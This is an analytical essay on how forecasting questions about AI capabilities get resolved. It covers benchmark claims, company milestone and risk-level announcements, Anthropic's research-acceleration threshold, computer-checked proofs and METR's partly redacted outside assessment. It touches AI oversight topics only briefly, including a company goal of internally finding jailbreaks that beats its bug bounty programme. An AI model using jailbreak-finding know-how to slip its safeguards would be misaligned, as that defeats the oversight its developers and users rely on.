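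The o3 result fits most of the rules in Manifold's text. The contest had to be the most recent one, which the 2024 Olympiad still was. The AI could use unlimited computing power, but only within the time allowed to a human. OpenAI said it had followed the official rules, but its description of the o3 test gives the number of submissions and not the running time. The AI also could not have seen the problems before. OpenAI said that o3's training data ended before the contest and that a search had found no trace of the problems in it. The result also had to be "reasonably verifiable", and this is the weakest point, because an outsider could check the scoring of a submitted program but not the training data or the running time.

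Resolving the question as yes was still reasonable, because OpenAI stated the conditions in some detail and the score was about 35 points above the threshold. But February 3 is the date of a report, and OpenAI did not say when the model had reached gold level. Incomplete reporting affects dates in the opposite direction from scores, because the first reported date is an upper bound on when the capability first existed.

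Outsiders who tested public models would have got a very different impression. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) reports scores between 89 and 138 points for three public models on the 2024 problems. The models and set-up were different, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of making 1,024 attempts. OpenAI's own tests of o1-ioi come closer to isolating it. With 50 submissions per problem, the system scored 156 points on average when OpenAI chose the programs at random and 213 when it used its selection method. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just enough for gold. A report of "gold-level performance" would therefore have been almost useless without the number of submissions.

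In October 2025, a team at NVIDIA published a gold-level result that others could reproduce. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold on the 2025 problems using gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Their method generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks the groups and submits programs from them in turn. They say that earlier claims for private models often came with "undisclosed methods". A forecaster who cared about whether outsiders could check the result might therefore date the milestone to October rather than February, eight months earlier.

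### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

An outsider could give the Olympiad problems to another model, but only OpenAI can run OpenAI-Proof Q&A. The test consists of 20 technical problems, each of which delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. The model gets the code and records from the time and has to find the cause of, for instance, an unexpected drop in performance. It gets one graded attempt at each problem.

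AI Digest's survey for 2026 included a question on this test, and Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* reproduces the criteria. The question resolves to the best performance reported by that date. If OpenAI changes the set of tasks, the latest official version counts. If OpenAI publishes no results in 2026, the question resolves as ambiguous. Lifland has the final say. He also resolved the 2025 survey and, for that reason, kept his name off its leaderboard.

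OpenAI published results in 2026 in its system cards, which describe how new models performed in safety and capability tests. In February, it reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex, a model from December 2025. In March, it gave GPT-5.2-Codex's score as 8.33%, the highest on the test. In April, it compared three newer models, of which GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest at 5.8%.

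When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, it dropped the test, explaining that some of the problems were "not solvable under test conditions", which made scores hard to interpret. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) left the test out again for the same reason.

The ambiguity clause covers only a whole year without results, so it doesn't apply. Unless OpenAI publishes a higher score before the end of December, the question should resolve to the lowest range, below 10%. At one point, Manifold's traders gave that range a 6% chance and thought a score of 30% to 40% was most likely. Even if the question resolves against them, they may have been right about the models' abilities, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra would have scored.

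Another OpenAI test, which measures whether models can find 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, suggests that the models did improve. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% in April, and GPT-6 Astra scored 78% in September. The scores may not be comparable, because OpenAI sometimes changes its test conditions between system cards. The debugging test also can't count as the "latest official version" of OpenAI-Proof Q&A, because OpenAI reported both tests together in April.

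OpenAI's reason for dropping the test is plausible. If some problems have no solution, each one lowers the highest possible score by five points. The test was also too coarse to rank these models, since the gap between 8.33% and 5.8% is about half a problem. And a company trying to hide progress in automating its own research would be unlikely to have published the 78%. But outsiders can't check which problems were faulty, or whether OpenAI ran the test on its newer models before dropping it.

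The fault also affects the scores already published. An 8.33% score means the model solved 1.67 of the 20 problems, presumably as an average over several runs. If four of the problems were unsolvable and OpenAI reissued the score for the other 16, it would be 10.4%. The reissued score would count as the latest official version, so the question would resolve to the next range up even though the model's answers had not changed.

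## Questions that turn on a company's own milestone or risk announcement

Some questions depend on a company announcing that it has reached a milestone or placed a model at some level of risk. Unlike a benchmark question, which resolves on a number, these resolve on what a word such as "intern", "high" or "met" covers. The company chooses the word and may define it only after people have made their forecasts.

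### Reading an announcement in five steps

A resolver can deal with a vague announcement as follows:

1. Record the exact words, the speaker and the date, along with any definition the company gives. A headline is no substitute.
2. List the states of the world that the words allow.
3. Compare each state with the resolution criteria.
4. If all the states fall on the same side, resolve the question.
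5. If they don't, ask the company to clarify. If it has not done so by the cut-off date for evidence, apply the default rule.

Suppose a company announces that its model scored "more than 80%" on a benchmark, and the criteria require at least 85%. The score could be 82%, which would resolve the question as no, or 91%, which would resolve it as yes, so the resolver asks the company for the figure. A reply of "87%" settles the question, as does the less precise "in the high eighties". "About 85%" does not, because the company might have rounded up from 84.6%.

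The second step is to identify every state consistent with the company's wording, regardless of how likely each one is. The strategic reading, that the score is barely above 80%, belongs in a forecast. A resolver who relied on it would be guessing at the company's motive, and another resolver might guess differently. If the question resolves no by default, a forecaster also has to account for the chance that the company never answers the resolver's query.

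A sensible limit for the list of states is to include only those that a competent reader would consider possible if the company were honest and careful. A resolver who also included the possibility that the company is lying or that its test software is broken could never resolve anything. The list needs to be wider when the criteria require independent proof.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

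On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two targets in a livestream. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes him as calling it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Harvey (2025), in *OpenAI's Plan*, took the 2028 target to mean an AI that handles entire research projects on its own. In the quoted statement, Altman did not say what an intern-level assistant would have to do.

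On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It also defined the term.

| | Altman's sentence, October 2025 | OpenAI's definition, September 2026 | Measurements in the text of the September post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | "Intern-level AI research assistant" | Carries out "well-defined research tasks" | Agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday |
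| Supervision | Not stated | "Under human direction" | Over half of successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention |
| Length of task | Not stated | Includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Figure given for tasks of four to eight hours |
| Success rate | Not stated | Not stated | Generally rose from January to July |

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. This is a fair complaint about the process, but it doesn't make the definition unreasonable, because real interns do work on well-defined tasks under direction. However, Altman's words would also have fitted a harder test, and OpenAI chose its test when it already knew how its system performed.

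The measurements only partly support the claim. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1-workday figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds a full workday to the total. The intervention figure is more relevant, and it fits a definition that includes human direction.

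Under the five steps, the announcement settles a question on whether OpenAI would say by the end of September that it had reached its goal, but not one on whether the system usually succeeds at tasks of a few days. The phrase "can carry out" could describe a system that finishes nine such tasks in ten or, more loosely, one that finishes one in ten.

### The word "autonomous"

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the chance of reaching a milestone whose criteria require a system described as "autonomous" and capable of taking on research problems. After the September announcement, its estimate was 43%, citing deep ambiguity over whether the announcement met the criteria.

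OpenAI wrote "automated" rather than "autonomous", and "under human direction" suggests less autonomy. The announcement could describe a system that works on an assignment for two days without asking for help, which many people would call autonomous even though a human chose the task. It could also describe a system that a researcher has to correct every few hours. These two systems fall on different sides of the criteria, so a resolver should ask OpenAI which one its system more closely resembles.

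The 43% reflects both the chance that a resolver would accept the September post and FutureSearch's view of when laboratories would achieve, and admit to, experiment loops that run with no human steering. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that the resolver accepts the post and, if not, a 24% chance that a later statement qualifies. Her total is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.24, or 43%. Another forecaster could reach the same total with a 10% chance of acceptance and a 37% chance of a later statement. Readers who saw only the total could not tell that the two forecasters disagreed about both the resolver and the technology.

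OpenAI's second report, also titled *Research acceleration*, added figures on November 18 for agents working alone. It estimates that they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The completion rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

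These figures weaken the case that the system is "autonomous" in the strongest sense. If agents complete about a third of the tasks that fill most of a working day, they probably complete fewer of those that take several days. A question that required unaided success on most of these longer tasks would probably resolve no, while one that required only some unaided successes on tasks of four hours or more would clearly resolve yes. The report also uses the phrase "autonomous agent success rate", which a lenient resolver could count as OpenAI supplying the missing word. A strict resolver would object that the phrase describes single tasks, not the research intern.

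The rise since March is less certain than the October level. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). A hypothetical mix of two kinds of work shows how large that effect could be. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks and serving code 80%, the October rates give an overall success rate of 36%. If monitoring makes up 60%, the overall rate is 57%, so changing the mix of tasks alone raises it by 21 points.

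Readers can also get very different task lengths from the same data by requiring different success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments. "A few days" and "16 minutes" can both be true of one system because OpenAI's definition of an intern doesn't include a success rate.

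Criteria that mention "research problems" also raise the question of who supplies the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one of them credited Codex with key insights. A system that contributes insights in conversation does more than carry out assigned tasks, but it still isn't taking on a research problem alone.

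### Risk levels that the company assigns

AI companies also publish frameworks that sort their models by how dangerous they could be. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas of risk. The 2025 AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI's rating in each area would rise during the year. Epoch AI gives the median forecasts and the outcomes.

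| Area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Annulled |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

Forecasters did worst on the second row. A model would reach the high level if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, or if it gave meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training who wanted to create a known kind of weapon. Many respondents argued that novel threats would be hard to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but meeting the other condition was enough. Someone who gave 15% to the first condition and 40% to the second, and thought them independent, should have forecast 1 − 0.85 × 0.60, or 49%, rather than the 15% she would have reached by considering only the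 first.

Epoch AI suggests that some respondents may also have overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report a higher risk. That overestimate can't have been the main cause, since it should have lowered the forecasts in the other areas too.

The persuasion question failed for a different reason. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, so it no longer assigned the rating that the question depended on. A default rule of "no unless OpenAI assigns the high level" would have resolved the question as no, and forecasters who said 40% would have received a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But that no would have reflected an edit to a policy document rather than a change in how persuasive models were. Annulment was the better outcome, although it left the underlying question about persuasion unanswered.

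A developer's statement that a model did not reach a threshold leaves less doubt than silence does. FutureSearch reports that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon marks two AI research thresholds as "CCL not reached" (a CCL, or Critical Capability Level, is the company's term for a danger threshold). One threshold concerns automating machine-learning research and the other accelerating it. A resolver can therefore enter a no for that model. DeepMind could still report a crossing for a later model, and in October FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at about 31%.

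### Levels applied as a precaution

In a precautionary classification, a company applies a risk level, or the safeguards that go with it, without finding that the model has reached that level. This makes sense when tests are slow or inconclusive and underestimating the risk would be much worse than overestimating it.

Suppose extra security for a model costs a company $5 million, and leaving a dangerous model without it would cause $100 million of expected harm. The security is worth buying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. An outsider who infers from the tighter security that the model is dangerous could therefore be wrong nearly 19 times in 20.

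OpenAI made such a decision before it launched GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, it confined the model to higher-security research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model "may have critical cyber capabilities", according to the September post on research acceleration. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The company moved much of that computing power to other models, so its research as a whole was disrupted less than the figure suggests.

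"May have" is consistent with the model having critical capabilities or lacking them. The disclosure is therefore enough to resolve a question about whether OpenAI would restrict a model over possible critical cyber risk, but not one about whether OpenAI had found such a capability. A question about whether Astra had the capability would need other evidence.

The AI Digest questions were about the level itself, so they would have resolved yes whether a rise was precautionary or confirmed. Someone who uses such a question to track danger should check which kind of rise occurred.

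### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, contains a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. This second way counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

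Under the policy, the second route depends on whether Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling. Expectation is enough because the research behind a new model is already over by the time the model's scores show faster progress.

Anthropic's public position changed in about two weeks. On October 26 it published its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards. In an amendment of November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider the model to have met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. On November 10 it declared the threshold met in a second amendment, "based on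 what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and added that the determination did not rest on observations of current models.

As Zinner notes, the last two documents are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But they lead to different answers to similar-sounding questions.

| Question | Answer on November 10, 2026 |
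|---|---|
| Does Anthropic declare that it has met its threshold? | Yes |
| Does Anthropic say that it has observed the doubling? | No |
| Has Anthropic met the threshold as its policy defines it? | Yes, if the resolver accepts Anthropic's expectation as reasonable |
| Has AI-assisted research in fact doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic? | The statement doesn't settle it |
| Does Anthropic consider that Mythos 5.2 meets the threshold? | No |

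The only difficulty in resolving the "declares" question is deciding which sources count. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by November 12. A contract that accepted only those pages could not have resolved yes by then, even though the company had told investors two days earlier.

The "observes" question requires the company to report having measured the doubling, so it should stay at no by default until such a report appears. Anthropic's statement doesn't include one. The filing doesn't strictly deny that Anthropic has seen a doubling, because a company can observe something and still base its decision on other grounds, and "our overall rate of progress" even sounds like an observation.

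Of the three verbs, "has" is the most likely to mislead. The answer to "Has Anthropic met the threshold?" can be yes on the basis of an expectation, because the policy defines the threshold that way, but the answer to "Has progress doubled?" is yes only if the doubling has already happened. The statement is consistent with a pace that has already doubled or one that is 1.6 times the baseline and rising. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, now at the outside evaluator METR, thinks the threshold has probably been crossed already. Her view draws on METR's study of Anthropic's internal data, so it adds evidence that is not in the filing.

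The answer about Mythos 5.2 is also open to dispute. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that Anthropic could not confidently rule out the acceleration only days after METR estimated it at about 1.9 times. But that estimate was for a newer internal model, which thezvi describes as reasonably close in capabilities to Mythos 5.2. The objection makes no difference to a question about what Anthropic considers true, but it is a good reason not to rely on the system card alone when the question is about what is actually true.

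Question writers also have to say which version of the policy they mean. Version 3 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and specified the first in version 3.1. If half of all progress came from researchers' work and half from extra computing power, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the rate of progress by only 50%.

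A declaration that rests on expectation is also hard to prove wrong. The filing doesn't say when the doubling will happen, how large it will be or which future models it involves. If progress slowed in 2027, it would still be true that in November 2026 Anthropic expected a doubling, and a yes on the "declares" question would stand.

### Ninety percent of which code?

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. The second part can hardly be proved wrong, because "may" allows any outcome. The first part has a number and a date, but it is unclear which code the 90 percent refers to.

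In the autumn, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether 90% of all code at Anthropic came from the model, Amodei answered "on many teams" but "not uniformly". News articles reported the 90% figure. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, checked the claim against Amodei's statements and against conversations with Anthropic employees.

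Two reporters at The Information had already judged Amodei's forecast against all code everywhere. They asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade it, and Claude gave him an F. Claude's figures came from industry surveys and are rough, but they are so far below 90% that better ones would hardly have changed the grade.

| What counts as "the code" | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
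| All code, everywhere | About 40% | Claude, for The Information |
| Code that goes into production, everywhere | 20% to 25% | Claude, for The Information |
| Merged code at Anthropic | Around 50% | Greenblatt |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | Around 90% | Greenblatt |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Greenblatt |

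Merged code is code that programmers have added to a shared project, where colleagues may use it or the company may deploy it. Counting scripts that run only once can greatly raise AI's share of a company's code. Suppose a company merges 100,000 lines, half of them written by AI, and its staff also had AI write 400,000 lines of one-off scripts. AI's share is 50% of the merged lines and 90% of all the lines.

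The gap between teams has a similar effect. If a third of the lines come from teams where AI writes 90% of the code, and the rest come from teams where it writes 30%, the average is 50%. Amodei's answer to Benioff is consistent with such a company and with one that averages 88%, so a resolver with a threshold of 70% would have to ask for the average. The answer is hard to reconcile with an average of 90% across the whole company.

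In an earlier remark, in September 2025, Amodei put Claude's share of the code written at Anthropic at "70, 80, 90%". This would not resolve a question with a threshold of 90%, because only the highest of the three figures meets it. All three exceed a threshold of 60%, but a resolver would still have to know which code he was counting, and Greenblatt's estimate of the share of merged lines was below 60%.

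Greenblatt judged Amodei's forecast by merged code at Anthropic, which he considered a charitable choice, and concluded that the forecast had probably failed. A commenter on *Dario Amodei*, a forum post about the forecast, doubted that the choice was charitable, since companies that write routine software might use AI for a larger share of their code than a company building something new. However, Anthropic also has unusual reasons to use its own product. Greenblatt and the commenter agree that Amodei was probably wrong about the date.

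Amodei was less wrong about the direction. Greenblatt expected the share to reach 90% some 9 to 15 months after the forecast, under a reasonable definition. Daring Fireball had noted the forecast as a likely joke when it was made. A year later, in March 2026, its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei had not been exactly right but had erred mainly by being too facile. A question with a deadline of September 2025 should have resolved no on any of the company-wide or industry-wide measures of merged or production code, but a deadline six months later would have made it much harder to resolve.

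Even if the question clearly resolved yes, the percentage of code written by AI wouldn't show how much faster the work goes. Greenblatt guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. One reader replied that he would be surprised if they were less than four times as productive when the 90% counted only committed code.

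### When a company's word is enough

One argument for taking company statements at face value is that outsiders often lack the information to check them. Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, can count how often its researchers step in to help an agent. If resolvers refused all such figures, many questions about internal models would never be answered. A rule that accepts them is also easy to apply and predict, so forecasters don't have to guess how sceptical a resolver will be.

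Companies also disclose unflattering information. One reported a 25% success rate for its research intern on serving code, and said that most of the intern's successes on longer tasks needed human help. It would have had little reason to include either if it only wanted to promote the intern. Anthropic told prospective investors that it had previously missed an acceleration in its own research, which doesn't help its reputation as a careful developer.

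Some kinds of document are subject to checks. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate the business claims in a draft filing. Greenblatt says he believes specific, precise and non-speculative claims in Anthropic's system cards because there are more mechanisms to prevent falsehoods there. He puts little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, especially when Amodei would benefit from listeners being mistaken.

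A company can strengthen its case further by fixing the test before it knows the result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February 2026 to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that would match or beat everyone in the company's bug bounty programme. Anthropic said then that it would compare the two sets of findings in a report. In October it declared the goal complete after such a comparison. The company still graded itself, but unlike OpenAI with the research intern, it could not choose the test after seeing the result. A strict resolver's only question might be whether bounties on safeguards against biological weapons were enough, since the goal had also mentioned chemical weapons.

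The first argument against relying on a company's announcement is that same advantage in knowledge, because a company that alone holds the evidence can present the favourable part and few people can object. In the Benioff interview, Amodei qualified his claim within seconds, but the unqualified version spread. Greenblatt faults him for never clearly correcting it.

Even when an announcement has been through legal checks, a company's incentives can affect its timing. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if something goes wrong, so Anthropic may have had a reason to declare early that it had reached its threshold. It may also have had a reason to wait, since the declaration brings extra security work and awkward questions. Outsiders can't tell which reason was stronger because Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts, saying they could help other AI developers.

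These objections apply mainly to capability questions. If the question is whether Anthropic will declare something, the declaration resolves it, whether or not the claim is true. For a capability question, a resolver should give more weight to how specific the statement is than to the company's reputation. OpenAI's 46% figure comes with a task length, a time period and a description of what was measured, so a resolver can reasonably accept it for a question about those tasks. The definition given for "research intern" has no success rate, so a resolver who accepted it for a question about autonomous research would have to guess the rate.

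## Evidence that does not rest on the developer's word alone

A developer's honesty matters much less when the model's output is itself the evidence. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the help of the company's AI, Claude. Other people could confirm that the proof was correct without knowing how he and Claude had worked.

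### Proofs that a computer can check

The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks the proof using basic axioms of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another.

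To check that the proof addressed the right statement, volunteers also compared Alpöge's theorem with the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and found that the two matched exactly. The volunteers ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof in case the original files contained malicious code. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the results. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the proof file byte for byte. On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof.

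Even with evidence this good, the answer to a forecasting question depends on its resolution source and deadline. Alpöge made the discovery late on November 15 and then asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it. With a deadline of November 18, a question about whether the capability existed should resolve yes, but one about whether it had been reported should resolve no. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a question that resolves only when it awards the prize can't resolve yes before late 2028.

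The Lean check also covers only the mathematics. Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". That is enough to resolve a question on whether an AI has helped prove the hypothesis. The main evidence on whether an AI could prove it alone is his own account, which describes a collaboration. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* adds that the published documents contain no procedure that an ordinary subscriber could repeat, so they do not settle a question about access either.

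The same limit had already appeared in a dispute in September. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and wrote it out fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on the problem and alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. A proof checker cannot determine who had an idea first, or confirm OpenAI's statement, reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, that the model needed about 88 hours to find the solution.

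### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the arguments.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had broken an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 more. These 17 make up 2.4% of all the manuscripts, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate because few people had had time to read the full set. Sutherland expects that most of the results are correct or fixable, but that some of the proofs without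 Lean code contain errors, possibly serious ones.

If a question names a problem and the manuscript includes a Lean proof of the right statement, the resolver can run the check and enter a yes within days. Without a Lean proof, waiting for specialists is safer, though it can take months. The wait may be longest in fields where Lean proofs are rare. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

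The release is much less useful for a question about the model's success rate. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing the 372 families of results by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but a family may cover several problems, and OpenAI may have left out correct solutions that it considered minor. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

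It is also unclear who chose some of the problems. Several mathematicians found certain questions so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. A model that chooses its own problems may choose ones it can solve. Forecasting question writers can avoid this difficulty by naming the problem in advance.

### Which capabilities leave evidence that outsiders can check

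Outsiders can check an output if checking is much easier than producing it and doesn't depend on how the model did the work. Examples include mathematical proofs, the prime factors of a large number, a schedule that beats the best known one, and a program that has to pass a fixed set of tests.

A working attack on a computer system is easy to check as well, but publishing it could cause great harm. The developer can instead show it to the company that makes the software, which can confirm that it works. Checking claims about persuasion, medical advice or managing a long project requires recruiting people and measuring what happens to them, and the developer often controls access to the model.

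Computer-checked outputs mainly help resolve forecasts as "yes", because a single proof is enough to show that a model can solve a problem. Showing that a model can't solve it is the hardest case, since no output can rule out that the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or more computing power.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

No output can show that AI has sped up a company's research, because the speed of research depends on everything the company does. The best outside evidence so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

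The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

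Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

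| Measurement or judgement | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the first explanation is right, part of the measured acceleration is not real.

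The internal models substantially changed the estimate. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to defend. An honest resolver with only public data could therefore have resolved a question about acceleration as "no".

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, although it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

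In interviews and informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is consistent with the estimate of a doubling, because experiments take time and computing power however quickly people write the code. But a resolver who used the employees' figure for a question about the pace of progress would greatly overestimate it.

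### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, since Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

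Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster and so worsen the risks that METR worries about. The argument is serious, but it also suits a company with competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would help rivals.

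A reason not to publish the full report does not explain why nobody else may read it in confidence. Anthropic declined to give the report to a committee of the British House of Commons. The committee's chair, Byrne, replied on December 4 that a case for withholding material from publication is not a case for withholding it from Parliament, and he asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026).

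METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and criticized how the public version described a redacted estimate. In that version, Anthropic reported that AI had produced a significant speed-up, but not yet a doubling. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

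The public wording accurately described the central estimate. But a forecaster who saw only that sentence might reasonably have guessed 1.5, and would then have been too confident that the doubling was still some way off. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

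In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about the previous risk report, from February. It thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR's criticisms included the sample size and framing of a staff survey. An evaluator that publishes such reviews is not just repeating what the company tells it.

### Resolving a question when the evidence is withheld

METR's conclusion can resolve a question if the answer is far enough from the threshold. Every estimate of the speedup that METR reports is above 1, so a resolver can answer yes to whether Anthropic's progress has sped up at all. But the estimates fall on both sides of 2, so they don't settle whether the pace has at least doubled. Seeing the redacted evidence might not help, since METR saw it and is still unsure.

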